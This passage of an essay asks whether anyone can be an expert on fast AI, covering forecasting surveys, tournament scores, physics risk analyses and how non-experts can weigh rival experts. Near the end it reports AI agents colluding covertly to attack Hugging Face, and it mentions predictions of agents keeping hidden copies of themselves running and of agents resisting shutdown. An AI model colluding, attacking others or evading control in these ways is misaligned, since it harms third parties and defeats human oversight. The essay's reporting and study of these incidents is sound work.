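| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
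| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | No |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 | 2027 | No |
| Match the top competitors in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | No |

Alexander found the 2016 group's accuracy "mind-boggling". By his count they expected six milestones too early and six too late, and only Angry Birds fell outside the range they were 90% sure of. His table supports a slightly cooler verdict. Of the 11 milestones the researchers had dated to 2023 or earlier, five had happened by then, which is about what good median forecasts should produce. Of the 21 they had dated later, six had also happened already. So the dates were about right on average, but the researchers weren't very good at telling which abilities would come first. (The counts are approximate, because Alexander's tables for the two surveys disagree about whether AI had reached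 two of the milestones.)

The 2022 group did much worse. Nine milestones arrived earlier than they expected, and none arrived on time or late. Some had already happened when the survey went out. An AI called Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the researchers expected this to happen in 2027. They may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done, but that doesn't explain their forecasts for five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey closed. Their median forecasts put those four to ten years away. The order in which they expected milestones to be reached had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

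AI researchers probably didn't become much worse at forecasting in six years. Alexander's explanation is that many respondents based their forecasts on how hard a task sounded, giving about three years for tasks that sounded easy, five to ten for harder ones, and about fifty for very hard ones, whatever the year. Between the surveys, the median forecast moved three years later. It would not have moved if researchers had kept to their dates, and it would have moved six years if they had always given the same number of years. Forecasts made this way will look accurate if progress happens to match them, as it did after 2016, so one good round is not enough reason to trust a forecaster.

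Metaculus, whose users make frequent, scored forecasts, did better on ordinary AI questions than a simple formula based on past frequencies, but its advantage was 0.88 points on 56 AI questions, compared with 1.25 on all 1,373 questions. Its forecast for when a weak form of general AI would arrive has also shifted repeatedly. It started at 2055, fell to 2033 after the language model GPT-3 came out in 2020, and then moved about 15 years later "for approximately no reason", in Alexander's view. It fell sharply again in spring 2022, when Google published results suggesting that bigger models would keep improving. Some forecasters said those results only confirmed what they already half expected.

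A forecast based on an explicit model has also changed. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated when someone could afford enough computing power to train an AI comparable to the brain, and got a median date of 2052 for AI that could transform the world. Two years later she changed it to 2040, partly because language models had impressed her more than she expected and partly because she had corrected some inputs. Alexander still thinks these forecasts are better than nothing. He argues that people who hear only that nobody knows the date tend to feel free to believe whichever date they already preferred.

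### The 2022 tournament

The surveys took little of anyone's time and offered no reward for being right. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, asked for much more. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, some on AI and others on nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general. They made forecasts, discussed them in teams and wrote up their reasons, and they could win money both for accuracy and for arguments that persuaded other people. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median estimates of the risk from AI:

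| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The death of over 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Experts and superforecasters disagreed more about AI than about any other danger. For all causes together, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the experts' median chance of extinction by 2100 as 6% and the superforecasters' as 1%. The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 4%, almost twice their estimate for an AI catastrophe, but they thought AI was more likely to cause extinction.

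Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other in four months of argument. Participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format. One said he had never changed his mind in a comment thread, and another said they often waited over a week for feedback and had forgotten the question by then. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. But the format can't be the main reason, because the institute's 2023 collaboration had fewer people, used video calls and spent more time on AI, and its two sides hardly moved either.

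Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that supports their own side once they no longer risk an embarrassing score. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. That fits their explanation, but it also fits an honest belief that AI will be dangerous only when it is much more capable. The worried participants also overestimated how worried everybody else was about the long run, which is harder to explain by such a belief.

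There are two reasons to be careful with the numbers. First, about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Second, the answers weren't always consistent. After the tournament, the organisers asked how likely it was that AI would bring a year of explosive growth by 2070, with the world economy at least 15% bigger than in any earlier year. The AI experts' median was 15%, but they gave only 5% for such a year by 2100 from any cause, which should be at least as likely. As Hadshar notes in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the superforecasters made the same mistake on a smaller scale, with 3.8% and 3%.

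The wording of the question could matter even more. In a separate survey of the public, the institute found that people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when it asked for odds instead of percentages. One of its employees expected the effect to be weaker among tournament participants, who had thought much more about probabilities.

### How the tournament's forecasts scored

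By the summer of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that both groups had badly underestimated AI. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. The other three results below are scores on tests of competition mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and understanding long texts (QuALITY).

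| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | AI experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The experts predicted all four results better than the superforecasters did. If you had trusted the two groups equally in 2022, the olympiad result alone should move you to 79% for the experts and 21% for the superforecasters. If the four results were independent, the combined odds would be about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. They aren't independent, because the same improvements in language models lie behind most of them. If you count all four as a single result of average strength, the odds fall to about 3 to 1. That is real but not overwhelming evidence that the AI experts understood AI progress better, and even they gave the olympiad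 result only an 8.6% chance.

Another possible explanation for the experts' lead is that specialists in any technology expect it to advance quickly, and AI did. Climate technology advanced more slowly than either a different group of experts or the superforecasters forecast, and the experts were further off. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

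Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual participants did no better than assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. These assumptions did well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of many participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it showed no advantage over assuming that the trend would continue.

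Near-term accuracy did not show whose long-term estimates to trust, as the organisers had hoped it would. People who did well on the 38 questions gave neither higher nor lower estimates of long-term risk than people who did badly. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This was a weak test because many of the questions had nothing to do with AI, but on this evidence neither side can claim that the better forecasters agree with it.

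Participants who did best on reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict others' forecasts, gave lower estimates of the risk. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure gave a median 0.24% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole, but that top fifth was only five people. The superforecasters' advantage on the measure also came entirely from predicting the views of other superforecasters. Hadshar points out that they are a fairly small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so their advantage is not much evidence that they can predict what AI will do. One reader of the announcement offered Metaculus and the forecasting team Samotsvety as counterexamples, saying that both have excellent records and put the risk higher than the average superforecaster, but admitted that two examples don't prove much.

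### One forecaster's record

Group scores are little use for deciding whether to believe a particular person. The best-known examination of one person's record on AI risk is *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) by Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance. Yudkowsky had recently written that humanity was almost certain to die and could only hope to do so with dignity, and Garfinkel worried that newcomers were taking this on trust. He argues that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who has studied AI risk for a long time, even though Yudkowsky had probably thought about it for longer than anyone else.

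The most clearly wrong predictions are the oldest. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and thought it would probably wipe out humanity unless superintelligent AI came first. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. The project had its own programming language, Flare, described in its documentation as a way to solve problems that no other language realistically could.

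Other predictions are harder to score. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky expected a small team with a few deep insights and little computing power to build "a brain in a box in a basement" that would rewrite its own code and rapidly become superintelligent. He thought it at least plausible that the world's economic output would then grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Hanson put more weight on computing power and accumulated knowledge. Garfinkel thinks the following decade supported Hanson's side more, and on computing power it certainly did. Yudkowsky now warns about AI that companies grow without understanding it, so he has given up the programmers in a basement but kept the conclusion that everyone dies. Critics can reasonably ask why losing one of his premises didn't make him less confident. He could answer that the danger comes from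 what the AI can do once it exists, however it was built.

Garfinkel also criticises arguments that Yudkowsky treated as nearly decisive. One was that a sufficiently rational AI must behave as if it were maximising some quantity, and this was used to predict how dangerous it would be. Later critics argued that the mathematics implies very little about what real systems will do. Garfinkel is judging one side's arguments by whether he finds the other side's replies convincing, which isn't a track record in the ordinary sense.

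Garfinkel calls his examples cherry-picked in a section heading, and writes that a full review would surely make Yudkowsky look better. He also gave himself about a 50% chance of later wanting to correct something in the post. Yudkowsky had no time to check it before it came out, and had already disowned everything he wrote before 2003, including the two clearest misses. Garfinkel replies that twenty isn't all that young, and that Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast closely resembles his current one about AI, because in both cases he was unusually sure that a new technology would soon kill everyone.

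A list of someone's mistakes can't show how often they are wrong. A hostile reviewer could make the superforecasters look foolish by citing only the olympiad and the other three AI results. But Garfinkel's main claim doesn't require an error rate. He argues only that Yudkowsky's record isn't exceptional enough to justify exceptional trust, and a few serious misses are decent evidence for that. They are poor evidence that Yudkowsky is less reliable than other people who have made bold forecasts about AI for 25 years, because nobody has gone through those people's old writings in the same way. The misses also don't show whether Yudkowsky's arguments, which Garfinkel thinks people should read, are sound.

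### What would good dates settle?

Nearly all of these scores concern the first part of the fast-AI question, whether and when people can build human-level AI. The AI experts' better results on AI benchmarks are a reason to lean towards their dates. In the tournament, they expected an advanced AI, able to pass a long and difficult Turing test among other things, by 2046, while the superforecasters expected it by 2060. More evidence will come by 2030 from a question about whether Nick Bostrom will have said that AGI exists. The AI experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does say so, someone who had trusted the two groups equally should then put 90% of their trust in the experts. If he doesn't, the balance should barely change.

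Better forecasts of when AGI will arrive would do surprisingly little to settle how dangerous AI is. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070 and to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' median estimate rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The starting figures differ from those in the main tournament because only some participants answered. Under that assumption, the experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', compared with about nine times before.

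As in the 2023 collaboration, most of the disagreement is about what happens after human-level AI exists, and hardly any forecasts about that have been scored. None of the results above tests a forecast of how fast such an AI would think, how much it could speed up a laboratory's work, or what goals it would have. Some of the tournament's other questions for 2030, on the share of people in work and the share of the American economy that comes from software, will begin to test forecasts of AI's effects on society, but not forecasts of what an AI would do if it could think much faster than humans.

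## Can anyone be an expert on something that has never happened?

The argument that nobody is an expert on fast AI includes an exception for people with a tested theory, such as astronomers predicting an eclipse. Physicists and climate scientists have made several high-stakes predictions about things that had never happened. The outcomes of those predictions show when a theory can replace experience and how it can fail.

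### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

During the Second World War, the physicists designing the first atomic bomb asked whether its heat could make the nitrogen in the air undergo nuclear fusion. If the fusion heated the surrounding air enough to make it fuse too, the reaction would spread around the world. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculation at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the bomb.

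They compared how fast hot nitrogen gains energy from nuclear reactions with how fast it loses energy as its electrons radiate. The radiation escapes because air is too transparent to hold it in, and the fire can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Physicists understood the radiation well, but nobody had measured how often two nitrogen nuclei react, so the three assumed that nuclei reacted every time they touched. This was probably far too pessimistic, since measurements with neutrons had given reaction rates about a sixteenth as high.

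Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin became worryingly small at the highest temperatures, but no bomb of the time could have heated a large enough volume of air that much. Doing so for a ball of air 57 metres in radius would have taken more than a thousand tonnes of nuclear fuel, and the first bomb contained a few kilograms. The prediction relied mainly on the physics of radiation. The unmeasured reaction rate didn't matter much, because the answer was the same at its worst possible value.

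According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, physicists had ruled out the danger of igniting the air before the first test in July 1945, when Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on it. A seminar notice from the Institute of Physics of the Polish Academy of Sciences dates the written report to April 1946, so as a written forecast it covers only later and larger bombs. The report left open a remote chance that the air might burn in some less simple way, and it called for more work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

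### Collisions that nature has already made

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, smashes protons together at higher energies than any earlier accelerator. Before it started up, some people feared it might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the earth. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, answered mainly with evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space. Since the earth formed, more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision have hit it without destroying it. That is about a hundred thousand times as many collisions as the LHC was meant to make in its lifetime, and the sun has survived the equivalent of a billion LHCs.

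The argument is powerful because it works without any theory of what the collisions produce. It has one gap. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might fly straight through the earth, while one made in the LHC would tend to be slow and might stay. Ellis and colleagues closed the gap in stages:

1. Theory predicts that tiny black holes evaporate almost at once, by a process called Hawking radiation. Nobody has observed this directly.
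2. If they didn't evaporate, most would carry an electric charge, which would have stopped the fast ones inside the earth and sun long ago.
3. If they were somehow stable and neutral as well, very dense stars such as white dwarfs would have stopped them, and those stars have survived too.

*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article, is more critical. CERN's 2003 safety study relied on black hole evaporation and its 2008 review relied on cosmic rays, although both reached the same conclusion. The detailed analysis behind the later review depended on eight particular white dwarfs, yet a CERN committee called the result "proof". The later argument was still better, because it replaced a process that nobody had observed with evidence from stars that astronomers can see, although it is reasonable to be suspicious when the reasons for a conclusion change and the conclusion doesn't.

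### Climate models, scored decades later

Predictions that the world won't end are hard to score, for the same reasons as any forecast of extinction. Climate modellers, by contrast, predicted warming, and other scientists have since checked their predictions. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2001 with measurements up to 2017. Ten were consistent with the warming that followed. The earliest projections are especially impressive because scientists then thought the world had been cooling for decades.

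A projection of this kind combines physics, which gives the warming from a given amount of greenhouse gas, with a guess about how much gas people will emit. Hausfather and colleagues tested the physics separately by comparing how much warming each model predicted for a given change in greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate. On that test, 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations. The best-known failure is the middle scenario that James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988, which overestimated the warming by about 54%. The model's physics passed the test, and much of the error came from expecting too much methane and too many halocarbons (a family of industrial gases).

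Those counts slightly overstate the models' success. Several models from the 1970s left out the time the oceans take to warm up, which made their warming too fast, and every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made it too slow, so the two mistakes partly cancelled. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change, the average score was 0.69, with or without a correction for emissions. Still, the results are strong evidence that people who understand a system's physics can predict its behaviour decades ahead, even in conditions nobody has observed.

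The modellers did worst on emissions, which depend on what people decide to do. A forecast of catastrophe from fast AI also needs several guesses about people's decisions, including what the AI's makers would use it for and how governments would respond.

### Castle Bravo

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a new kind of hydrogen bomb at Bikini, in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons and the actual yield as 15. Other accounts give slightly different predictions, all far too low. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

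The test, called Castle Bravo, used a solid fuel containing lithium. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, only 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, and the designers underestimated how much the fuel would add to the explosion. They had left out a reaction involving the other form, lithium-7, which supplied a large part of the energy.

These designers were among the best nuclear physicists in the world. They knew the stakes, and their theory was sound and well tested, but their list of reactions was missing one. Checking the arithmetic for the listed reactions would never have exposed the omission. The atmosphere calculation, from the same laboratory, also depended on a list of reactions. Its worst-case assumptions protected it against a wrong number for a listed reaction, but much less against a missing reaction.

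### How to allow for a flawed argument

Three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute worked out what such mistakes should do to a probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when experts calculate the chance of a catastrophe, the result holds only if their argument is sound. Call the catastrophe X, and let A mean that the argument is sound. Then

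P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the chance of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks excellent, so you give it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, you still think catastrophe very unlikely, at one in a thousand. The total is

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

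or about one in a million, which is a thousand times the risk in the report. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, generous. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred if all of them got as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers never get retracted. They also distinguish three places where an argument can fail:

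- **The theory.** Lord Kelvin calculated from its heat that the earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay was producing more heat inside it.
- **The model**, meaning the way someone applies the theory to a particular case. Castle Bravo is their example.
- **The calculation.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

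Long arguments have more places to go wrong. An analysis for an earlier American collider put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year, but it took about 30 steps. If each step has a one in ten thousand chance of a mistake, the chance of a mistake somewhere is about 0.3%, which is over a million times the risk it calculated. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom did find a flaw in the safety case, after the collider had been running for five years. It had treated the earth's survival as evidence of safety, although people on a very lucky planet would have seen the same thing. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this, they still got a risk below one in a trillion per year.

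That result shows the method's weak point, the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. A bad proof that something is safe isn't evidence that it is dangerous, so you could set that chance at one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, and the total in the example would stay at about one in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to use. They used that uncertainty to argue that CERN needed more analysis, but a physicist could use it to argue that the correction is arbitrary.

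Even so, the formula rules out some claims. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists behind the LHC review, mentioned a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. No chain of human reasoning is reliable enough to justify that number, although the LHC may well be that safe.

### What the formula does to estimates for AI

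The correction matters most when the stated risk is tiny, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Ord and colleagues say that a small chance of error might turn 10% into 10.001%. But they have solid arguments in mind, and if the study of AI is as immature as Yudkowsky and Soares say, a serious flaw is much more likely than one in a thousand.

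The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration put the risk at 0.12%, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute puts it at 90%, assuming that governments don't respond aggressively. We can treat each figure as the result of an argument and suppose that the risk is 10% if that argument fails.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Sceptics' estimate becomes | Institute's estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|
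| 0% | 0.12% | 90% |
| 20% | 2.1% | 74% |
| 50% | 5.1% | 50% |
| 80% | 8.0% | 26% |

A modest amount of doubt multiplies the sceptics' estimate by 17 but lowers the institute's by less than a fifth. Estimates very close to 0% or 100% need extremely reliable arguments. With more doubt, both columns move towards 10%. No theory supplies that figure, so it could have been 1% or 30%. How much expertise is possible therefore depends on how good the theories about fast AI are. If they are all weak, people fall back on their priors, and an expert can offer little to change them.

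### What plays the part of theory for fast AI?

Nobody has a theory of fast AI that compares with nuclear physics. People rely on four partial substitutes.

| Substitute | What people have tested it on | How far it must stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws, which relate a model's errors to its size, data and computing power | How well language models predict text | From predicting text to doing a scientist's job, and from there to effects on the world |
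| Economic models of AI research | Older industries and a few years of data on AI | From AI that assists researchers to AI that replaces them |
| Arguments about goal-directed agents | Their logic, and simple artificial agents | To real systems, which may not pursue goals in the way the arguments assume |
| Experiments on present models | Systems that people can still supervise and switch off | To systems that are far faster and more capable, and that someone may have trained differently |

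Scaling laws are the closest thing to physics here, because developers can use them to forecast a large model's errors from small models before training it. They are good evidence that more computing power will keep reducing those errors for a while, but they help answer only the first part of the fast-AI question.

The economic models address a later step, whether AI could speed up its own improvement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers or chips. Their basic model has two loops. Past improvements in algorithms make new ones easier or harder to find, and they also make AI more capable, which helps with finding new ones. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises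 by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if

(direct effect of past improvements) + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

Suppose the direct effect is 0.3, a 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI 0.5% more capable, and AI that is 1% more capable finds improvements 0.8% faster. The sum is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7, so progress slows unless people keep adding researchers or chips. If the 0.8 doubled to 1.6, the sum would be 1.1 and progress would keep accelerating. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are hard to measure. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect has been well below 1.

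Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the condition holds if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain has been 9% per point since coding agents appeared, though it has been rising. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point would make research 2.4 times as productive, compared with 4 times at 15%.

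Uncertainty in the data makes the gap between 9% and 15% less meaningful than it looks. Published estimates of how fast AI algorithms as a whole improve range from 3.5-fold to 10-fold a year. Other things equal, using the higher figure would nearly double the estimated return on research effort, a change about as large as the gap. AI companies also publish nothing on how much computing power their AI researchers use. Two of the paper's nine economists call the calibration "very loose" in a July note about it, METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

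Other writers disagree about how strong the same feedback is likely to be and how visible it would be. *Lossy self-improvement*, a post on the blog Interconnects, accepts that AI will become central to building AI, but expects friction and repeated work to keep progress closer to a straight line. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) borrows the idea of a reproduction number, which epidemiologists use to tell whether an outbreak will grow. In its model, feedback can become strong enough to amplify itself before anyone sees progress speed up, and progress can also be rapid without self-amplifying feedback. If that is right, we can't tell from the pace of progress alone whether feedback has reached that strength.

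Even a perfect model of this feedback would leave much of the question about fast AI unanswered. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at most other useful work. Such an AI might be dangerous in computer security without being unusually good at laboratory biology.

The arguments about goal-directed agents have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with almost any goal would try to stay switched on, is hard to dispute given its assumptions, and it would apply to a system of any speed. But a real AI might not be that sort of agent. In Ord and colleagues' terms, the theory may be right while the model is wrong. Researchers can reduce this doubt for present systems by giving them a chance to cheat or resist and watching what they do, but they can't safely repeat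 the test on a system that might succeed.

All four lack something that made the physicists' predictions trustworthy. The LHC team could point to collisions that had already happened in nature, but a human-level mind running a million times faster has never existed in nature. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could assume the worst possible reaction rate and still get a reassuring answer. Assuming the worst possible aims and abilities for an AI makes catastrophe certain, and assuming the best possible ones removes all risk, so neither result is very informative. The nearest thing to a physicist's bound is the bottleneck formula, but it holds only if a fast AI has to do the work the same way people do.

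### Corporations, trading programs and a large group of agents

Perhaps people can learn from things that partly resemble fast AI. Large corporations can do things no individual can, and they sometimes pursue profit in ways that harm the public. Governments have centuries of experience in controlling them. But corporations are made up of people, who think at human speed and can refuse an order or talk to a journalist.

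High-frequency trading programs already act much faster than humans, buying and selling in a tiny fraction of a second. In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Automated trading made the fall worse, and a brief automatic pause in futures trading helped to stop it. People needed months to work out what had happened. The crash is evidence that systems can act too fast for people to supervise, and that safeguards set up in advance can work when nobody has time to decide what to do. However, the programs had narrow tasks and weren't trying to get around the pause.

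The closest precedent came in July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work separately, found ways to communicate and together attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI for METR and describe what they learned in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), who made the 2020 forecast based on computing power, lists five mistaken beliefs she had at the start, including how many agents took part and what their goals were.

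There is a fairly strong case that this sort of work is creating expertise. Evidence showed investigators which of their beliefs were false, and they now know things about groups of AI agents that almost nobody knew before. Kahneman and Klein say skill requires this kind of correction. It isn't yet frequent, but METR wants much more of it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes proposals for outsiders to establish whether agents deceived people or colluded, whether particular training caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause. Air travel became safer partly because investigators did similar work after crashes.

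Against this, each precedent lacks some of what makes fast AI frightening. Corporations are slow, trading programs have limited abilities, and the agents in July were many ordinary-speed systems working in parallel, which people could still stop and study. Experience with them could even mislead. Castle Bravo's designers knew a great deal about lithium-6, and that knowledge didn't warn them about lithium-7. Cotra's five mistakes also concerned something that had already happened, so forecasts about a far stranger system should probably be worse. (In fairness, she had little public information to go on.)

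The objection is convincing about a mind a million times faster than ours, but much less convincing about the next generation of agents. Someone who has studied hundreds of incidents could reasonably claim to be an expert on how such agents fail, and use that knowledge to predict new failures. In August 2026, Cotra made a prediction that others can check, writing that within six months the most advanced agents would probably be able to keep a hidden group of themselves running inside an AI company.

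## How can a non-expert judge between rival claims?

Suppose you hear two researchers, Rosa and Viktor, on the radio. Rosa calls fast AI an extinction risk, and Viktor calls the idea baseless. Their profiles are invented but typical of the real dispute. You can't check most of what they say, and you can't wait decades to see who was right. Goldman calls this the novice/2-expert problem and lists five kinds of evidence that a listener can use without becoming an expert.

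| Evidence | Rosa (extinction risk) | Viktor (baseless) |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments and rebuttals | Answers every objection except the one about slow experiments | Explains bottlenecks well, but never says what a fast AI would aim at |
| Agreement by others | 300 researchers signed her open letter | 500 signed his |
| Credentials and appraisals | Ten years at a safety institute, and praise from other safety researchers | Professor of machine learning with a major prize |
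| Interests and biases | Donors who worry about AI pay her salary | Owns shares in an AI company |
| Track record | Expected AI to win olympiad gold by 2025, and also to black out a whole country by then | Said in 2020 that language models would never write working programs, and that driverless cars would still be rare in 2025 |

### Arguments and rebuttals

Goldman distinguishes esoteric statements, which only specialists can check, from exoteric ones, which anyone can check. If Viktor says that fetching numbers from memory limits how fast a chip can run a model, most listeners have to take his word for it. If Rosa says that an AI must think a million times faster than people because transistors switch a million times faster than neurons fire, a listener can notice that her conclusion doesn't follow, because a single switch of a transistor isn't a thought.

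If you can't check the statements, you can still watch how the argument goes. If Viktor rebutted every piece of evidence Rosa offered and she never rebutted his, Goldman thinks that would be some evidence that he knows more, even though you couldn't tell whether his rebuttals were correct. In fact, Rosa and Viktor each leave one objection unanswered, so neither wins on this test. But you learn where each case is weakest, and you can look for someone who has tried to answer those objections.

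This kind of evidence works better for fast AI than for most scientific disputes, because non-experts can understand and check many of the important steps. For example, anyone can follow the arithmetic showing that if a tenth of a project's time is spent waiting, speeding up the rest can't make the project more than ten times faster. This kind of evidence works badly when one speaker is more polished than the other. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers may come from coaching. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert every time unless the expert can also debate. A written exchange is safer than a live one, because both sides have time to work out their best replies.

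### Why counting heads misleads

Viktor has 500 signatures and Rosa has 300, but Viktor's extra signatures might not be evidence that he is right. Goldman explains why with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once you know the guru's opinion, you learn nothing more from a thousand followers who share it. Similarly, hearing a rumour from four people is no better than hearing it from one if all four got it from the same source.

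He proves the point with Bayes' rule. Start with the odds that a claim is true, and multiply them by how much likelier each expert was to endorse it if it were true than if it were false. For the second expert, the comparison has to take the first expert's opinion as given:

new odds = old odds × P(X agrees | true) / P(X agrees | false) × P(Y agrees | X agrees, true) / P(Y agrees | X agrees, false)

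Suppose you start at 50% on the claim that fast AI is a serious extinction risk, and a researcher named Rosa endorses it. Researchers like her would endorse the claim 60% of the time if it were true and 20% if it were false, so her endorsement triples the odds and raises your probability to 75%. Now suppose a second researcher agrees with her.

| How the second researcher forms a view | Chance of agreeing with Rosa if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Your probability after both |
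|---|---|---|---|
| From separate evidence | 60% | 20% | 90% |
| By checking Rosa's argument for mistakes | 90% | 60% | 82% |
| By repeating Rosa's view four times out of five | 80% | 80% | 75% |
| By always repeating Rosa's view | 100% | 100% | 75% |

The second researcher's agreement is evidence that Rosa is right only if the researcher would have been less likely to agree if she were wrong. If someone sometimes disagrees with her, but no more often when she is wrong than when she is right, their agreement adds no evidence.

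A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. Suppose only two of Viktor's 500 signatories worked out a view for themselves, while five of Rosa's 300 did. If each independent opinion counts as odds of 3 to 1 for its side, Rosa's five combine to give 243 to 1 and Viktor's two give 9 to 1, a net 27 to 1 in her favour. Goldman gives the example that scientific creationists wouldn't become more credible than evolutionary scientists by outnumbering them.

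Nobody has a good count of independent opinions on fast AI. Many experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament had ties to the effective altruism movement, and the superforecasters often compared forecasts with one another, so neither group's opinions were fully independent. Because people in one field so often take their ideas from the same few colleagues, Goldman rejects some philosophers' view that we should assume experts are independent until somebody shows otherwise.

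An outsider can look for signs that experts reached their views independently, such as a researcher who came to the same conclusion from different evidence, or who published objections to an argument before accepting it. But relying on other people's judgment can also be reasonable. Levy points out that a biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust, and would be a worse biologist if she didn't. Telling healthy reliance from groupthink takes detailed knowledge of the field, so an outsider often has good reason to distrust a count of the experts on each side but can't correct it.

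A non-expert can use surveys to settle claims about what researchers believe. For example, the 2023 survey of AI researchers disproves both the claim that nobody serious worries about extinction and the claim that most experts expect it.

### Credentials and appraisals by other experts

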